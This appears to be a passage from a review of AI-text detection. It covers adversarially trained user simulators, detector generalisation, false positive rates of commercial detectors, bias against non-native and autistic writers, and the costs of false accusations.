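A developer should measure how detectable a simulator is after adversarial training by training a new classifier on the final version's output. The real and simulated conversations should come from users and tasks that were not used to train the simulator. A discriminator from the training loop is unsuitable for this test because the simulator has already learned to avoid the habits that the discriminator detects.

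*DIAL* provides the best evidence that adversarial training can work, because its researchers trained a new discriminator on each version of the simulator and accuracy still fell. Gul and colleagues did the same and found that their simulator had become easier to recognise. Competing rewards probably don't explain their result, because removing the rewards for coverage and ending made the simulator even easier to recognise. *DIAL* changed its simulator more gently, by correcting the least convincing messages in three short rounds, which may have created fewer new recognisable patterns. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure that this explains their different results.

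The evolved personas in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* and TRACER's simulated customers still need a test with a fresh classifier.

One fresh classifier may also be too weak or may have learned badly. Gul and colleagues trained each of theirs three times and used the most accurate, which guards against an unlucky run but not a weakness shared by all three. A developer should therefore try more than one kind of classifier. Accuracy or AUROC would also be more informative than the average probabilities Gul and colleagues report, which depend on how confident a classifier is as well as how often it is right.

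The classifier should also judge several conversations from the same source at once, to catch a simulator that keeps giving one safe reply.

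## Whether a classifier carries over to new writers and models, and what its errors cost

A developer can train a new classifier for every version of a simulator because they have labelled examples of its output. A moderator or editor usually has no such examples and must rely on a classifier that someone else trained on other people and other models. That classifier's error rates may then be very different from those in its original test.

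Researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the messages a classifier was trained on and those it is later used on. A new model or prompt changes the machine messages, which affects how many of them the classifier misses. New writers, or the same writers some years later, change the human messages, which affects the number of false positives. A new platform usually changes both. Another language can make a feature useless. For example, a list of polite English phrases won't match anything in a French message, even a polite one.

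### Models left out of training

Researchers measure how well a classifier carries over by testing it on a kind of text left out of its training data. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) does this separately for prompts, models and datasets. In its test of new models, for example, a detector trained on abstracts by Llama 70B classifies abstracts by seven models.

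Classifiers trained on text from old models can fail badly on text from new ones. *WaveDetect* (2026) reports that a RoBERTa classifier had an average AUROC of 0.60 on texts from 11 models and 0.44 on those from MPT, an older open-weight model. On successive versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash it averaged 0.31, which means it usually rated human text as more machine-like than Gemini's, and its AUROC changed by up to 0.55 between versions. Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is, averaged 0.80 on the same versions and changed by at most 0.08.

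Newer models are not always harder to detect, though. *LLMTrace* (2025) compared detection scores for 29 models with their release dates, and one of its two detectors did better on the newer ones, probably because its training data contained plenty of text from recent commercial models and little from small, old ones. Detection depended on whether the training data covered a model or a similar one.

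How well a classifier carries over also depends on its type. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, classifiers built from decision trees were the most accurate on familiar data, but linear ones carried over more consistently. Random forests, which are built from decision trees, may therefore be a poor choice for a moderator, even though they recognised simulated customers well.

### A kind of rewriting left out of training

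Someone can also pass a model's text through another model before sending it. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) tested this with passages about financial risk. A classifier that used counts of short character strings had to name which of seven models wrote the original passage, so guessing would be right 14% of the time.

| Kind of rewriting | Trained on originals only | Trained on all four kinds | Trained on the other three kinds |
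|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into another language and back | 96.3% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 51.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Imitation of company filings | 49.0% | 99.3% | 83.4% |
| Attempt to hide the source | 44.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The drop from 99.3% to 83.4% shows that an unfamiliar kind of rewriting can cause many more errors. But 83.4% is far above 49.0%, so training on some kinds of rewriting helped with one the classifier had never seen. Leaving out any of the other three made no real difference, probably because they resembled one another.

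These figures don't measure how well the classifier tells human text from model text. A similar classifier did that with an AUROC above 0.9999 after every kind of rewriting. But the human texts were paragraphs from company filings and the model texts were summaries, so the classifier may have recognised the kind of document instead of the author.

Armstrong also let a classifier decline to answer when it could not identify a single source, but this did not reliably prevent errors on unfamiliar text. It worked for paraphrases, where the classifier named a single source for only 6% of texts. For imitations of company filings, the classifier named one for 55%, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong.

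### Commercial detectors

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four ready-made detectors as a buyer would use them. Three were commercial (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero), and the fourth was a free RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 text. The human texts were 1,992 passages from before 2020. For each passage, four models, all since superseded, each wrote one on the same topic and of about the same length.

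The table shows the share of human passages that each detector wrongly flagged. Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds separately for each kind of text to maximize the gap between the share of model texts caught and the share of human texts flagged. They chose these thresholds using the same passages they scored, so the results look slightly better than they would in use.

| Kind of text | Average words | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
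|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 967 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 53% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 69% |
| News | 460 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 78% |
| Blogs | 199 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 65% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 52% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 31% |

The commercial detectors made few false accusations, but most of them were on short reviews, the texts closest to chat.

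Jabarian and Imas also tested passages of under 50 words, some of which OriginalityAI rejected as too short. With all genres combined, Pangram flagged about 1% of the human passages as AI-written and missed about 2% of the AI-written ones. GPTZero flagged about 2% and missed 9%, and RoBERTa flagged 38% and missed 24%.

Pangram's result is impressive for so little text, and it suggests that classifiers can sometimes identify short machine-written messages. Some of the machine passages may have been unusually easy to detect, though. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to imitate one crude joke from a 2002 blog, and the study used its polite refusal as the machine-written passage. Fifty words is also more than five times the average length of a message from the people who played customers.

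### A limit on false positives

Detectors score text on different scales, so a threshold of 0.5 can be strict for one and lenient for another. Jabarian and Imas suggest first deciding what share of human texts it is acceptable to flag, such as 0.5%. The user then sets each detector's threshold as low as that limit allows and compares how much model text each one misses.

| Source of the text | Pangram, threshold 0.5 | Pangram, 0.5% limit | OriginalityAI, threshold 0.5 | OriginalityAI, 0.5% limit | GPTZero, threshold 0.5 | GPTZero, 0.5% limit |
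|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3% | 0.1% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 0.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.2% | 0.4% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 2.9% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 18.8% | 9.6% | 0.9% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.7% | 0.4% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 100% |

Pangram and OriginalityAI missed less text under the limit because they had flagged almost no human passages at a threshold of 0.5 and so could use a lower one. RoBERTa missed over 99% of every model's text under the limit.

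GPTZero's 100% miss rate is misleading. It seems to have given its highest score to 14 human passages, or 0.7%, so it could keep false positives under 0.5% only by flagging nothing. Four or five fewer such mistakes would have changed the result completely. Under a 1% limit, GPTZero missed no more than 3% of any model's text.

The study also applied a limit of 0.01%, but 1,992 passages are too few to test it, because a single mistake is already 0.05%. With this limit applied, Pangram made one mistake and so exceeded it.

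A detector with low error rates on plain machine text may still miss text that has been rewritten to avoid detection. After Jabarian and Imas passed the model texts through StealthGPT, a rewriting tool sold for this purpose, GPTZero missed between 26% and 77% of them, depending on genre and model. Pangram missed at most 5%.

The research group Epoch AI tested the three commercial detectors again in June 2026, on passages of about 500 words by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The detectors missed at most 1% of the passages written from a basic prompt. When the models imitated a particular author's style from five sample passages, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and OriginalityAI 18%. For scientific writing, the detectors missed 24% to 29%.

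Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages. OriginalityAI flagged 4% overall and 10% of the fiction, although it had flagged almost none of the novels in the earlier test. The later test used a newer version of the detector and newer fiction, and either change could explain the difference. A buyer who relied on the earlier figure would have greatly underestimated how often the detector flags modern short stories written by humans.

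### How many flags are right

As in the earlier example of machine-written essays, many of a fairly accurate detector's flags can be wrong when models wrote only a small share of the texts. Suppose a model wrote 5% of the messages on a platform, and a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. Out of 10,000 messages, it flags 450 that the model wrote and 475 that people wrote, so only about 49% of its 925 flags are right.

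In general, if p is the share of messages written by a model, c the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

In the table, p stays at 5% and c at 90%, and only the false positive rate changes. The last column gives the chance that someone who never uses a model is flagged at least once in 100 messages, if the errors are independent.

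| False positive rate | Human messages flagged, per 10,000 messages | Share of flags that are right | Chance of a false flag in 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 475 | 49% | 99% |
| 1% | 95 | 83% | 63% |
| 0.5% | about 48 | 90% | 39% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 98% | 10% |
| 0.01% | about 1 | 99.8% | 1% |

Even at the 0.5% limit, one flag in ten would be wrong. Pangram's chief executive told 404 Media that its false positive rate was about one in 10,000, which would be low enough for most purposes. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need to run the detector on about 30,000 human texts without a single false positive.

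Errors are not independent, because each person's habits of style recur across their messages. Most people will therefore get fewer false flags than the last column suggests, and a few will get many more.

### Who gets the false flags

In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays as LLM-written but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025).

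The probable cause was simple vocabulary. The essays that all seven detectors flagged were more predictable than the rest. After ChatGPT edited the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged fewer of them, even though a model had now changed the text. After it simplified the American essays, the detectors flagged more of those.

A later study shows that better English does not always help. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 free detectors on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers, before and after a native speaker edited them. The table shows how many of the manuscripts from before ChatGPT each of five detectors flagged.

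| Detector | Original | Edited by a native speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |

MAGE, a trained classifier, flagged fewer manuscripts after editing, as the 2023 result would suggest, but Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ flagged more. A rate of 100% probably means the standard threshold was wrong for academic prose.

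Park and colleagues did not include manuscripts by native speakers, so they cannot tell whether non-native writers still fare worse. They show that the same person's writing can look more or less machine-written after a human edits it, depending on the detector. The 2023 finding is a sound warning about the detectors of that time, but it doesn't establish that every current detector is biased to the same degree, or even in the same direction.

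*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that the detector company Turnitin said its detector treated native and non-native writers differently only in texts of under 300 words. That may reassure a university that checks long essays, but not someone checking chat messages, since nearly all of them are shorter than that.

Chambers and Kelley looked at autistic writers, some of whom say readers and detectors mistake their style for a machine's. OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% from general Reddit forums. After the researchers cut every post to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference was statistically significant but small, and forum membership is only a rough sign of who is autistic. A detector built for GPT-2 is also weak evidence about current detectors.

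Their low rates cast doubt on much higher ones from what seems to be the same detector, which flagged 95% of the human passages in Jabarian and Imas's test at a threshold of 0.5 and 93% of Park and colleagues' original manuscripts. Genre can hardly explain so large a gap. The detector gives one probability for "real" and one for "fake", and reading the wrong one would turn a 5% false positive rate into 95%. If this happened, the RoBERTa figures in those two studies don't show how often the detector wrongly flags human writing.

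### What an accusation does

NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) describes a student who lost marks after a detector flagged an assignment about music. She messaged her teacher that she had written it herself and asked them to check it with a different detector. The teacher later said they had never seen the message.

In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI* (2026), the ghostwriter Sally McGraw says she sent a possible client a writing sample she had written herself, and the client replied that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw believes she lost the job because of the detectors, but the client told NPR that the reasons were experience and fit, not the detectors. The text alone can't show which account is right.

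Agreement between detectors is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they can make the same mistakes. If two detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts and their errors are independent, both will flag only one human text in 10,000. But if both react to the same writing habits, they will mostly flag the same people. Computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch told NPR that long dashes, lists of three and certain words can all contribute to a flag, and experienced writers use these too.

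Detectors can also mistake human writing for machine text because it was published and became part of a language model's training data. Such text is unusually predictable to the model, Callison-Burch said, and many detectors classify predictable text as machine-written. This may be why one detector labeled a passage from Janelle Shane's 2019 book about AI as machine-written with 98.7% confidence.

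### When human writing changes

Human style changes over time, so a classifier's false positive rate can rise even if the classifier and the models stay the same. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested this with a hypothetical in which LLMs became common after 2010, so only human text from 2010 or earlier was safe to train on. Ordinary trained classifiers then wrongly labelled more of the later human writing as machine-written. Classifiers trained on 2020 text had the same problem with writing from 2023 and 2025.

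The paper's remedy is to keep adapting the classifier with new, unlabelled text. Researchers can easily generate fresh machine text and collect a current mixture of human and machine text without knowing which is which. By comparing the two, they can update the classifier's model of human writing. The adapted versions' performance fell less after the change.

Researchers cannot assume that newly collected text is human, because models will have written some of it. If a model wrote 5% of the texts in a "human" test set and a detector caught 90% of those, its measured false positive rate would be 4.5% even if it never flagged a human-written text. In a training set, the same texts would teach the classifier to label some machine writing "human".

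Jabarian and Imas avoided this by using text from before 2020, and Epoch AI by using text from before 2022. People almost certainly wrote those examples, but they can't show how often the detectors flag someone writing today. Anyone building a labelled set now has to choose between older text with more reliable labels and newer, more representative text. The people recruited to play customers could also have used a model, though their messages averaged nine words, which suggests that few did.

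It is harder to tell whether people who write without a model are starting to sound like one. Park and colleagues found that professional editing changed detectors' scores much less for manuscripts from 2023 to 2025 than for earlier ones. For the detector MAGE, the average drop shrank from 0.130 to 0.031. That would happen if the later drafts already resembled polished text, but we can't tell from the scores whether the writers' own habits had changed or they had used a model to improve the drafts first.

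Some writers, by contrast, are deliberately changing their style in the hope of looking human. McGraw has given up the long dash, avoids certain words and leaves out some commas. The Authors Guild says that other authors have changed their style for the same reason. If many people do this, a classifier trained on their older work will be fitted to a style they no longer use. A developer can also tell a model to leave out commas.

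### Auditing a simulator and accusing a person

The developer of a user simulator can use a much less accurate classifier than someone who wants to accuse a person of using an LLM, because with enough test conversations, even an accuracy slightly above 50% shows that simulated and human messages differ. A wrong label harms nobody in such an audit, and differences between the training data and new writers or models are a small problem as long as the human examples come from the kind of users the chatbot will serve.

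A platform that only wants to know how much of its text comes from models can also use a fairly weak detector. The formula above can be turned round to give

p = (share of messages flagged − f) / (c − f)

In the example with 10,000 messages, the detector flagged 9.25% of them, so the estimated share written by models is (9.25 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 5%. This is correct, even though more than half of the individual flags were wrong. But the platform has to know the current false positive rate. If people's style had changed and that rate had risen to 7%, the detector would flag 11.15% of messages, and a platform that still assumed 5% would estimate that models wrote 7.2% of them.

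Accusing one person requires far more accuracy. If a model wrote 5% of messages and the detector catches 90% of these, its false positive rate has to be below about 0.05% for 99% of its flags to be right. A public accusation can also end a writer's career, which is much worse than losing one sale to a mistaken rejection. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* and has received a flood of machine-written stories, told NPR that submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation".

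To confirm a false-flag rate of 0.05%, a tester would need to run the classifier on about 6,000 messages from people who write like the accused and get no false flags. Park and colleagues had enough manuscripts to measure a rate that low, but their typical manuscript was 950 words long, so their rate is a poor guide for nine-word help-desk complaints.
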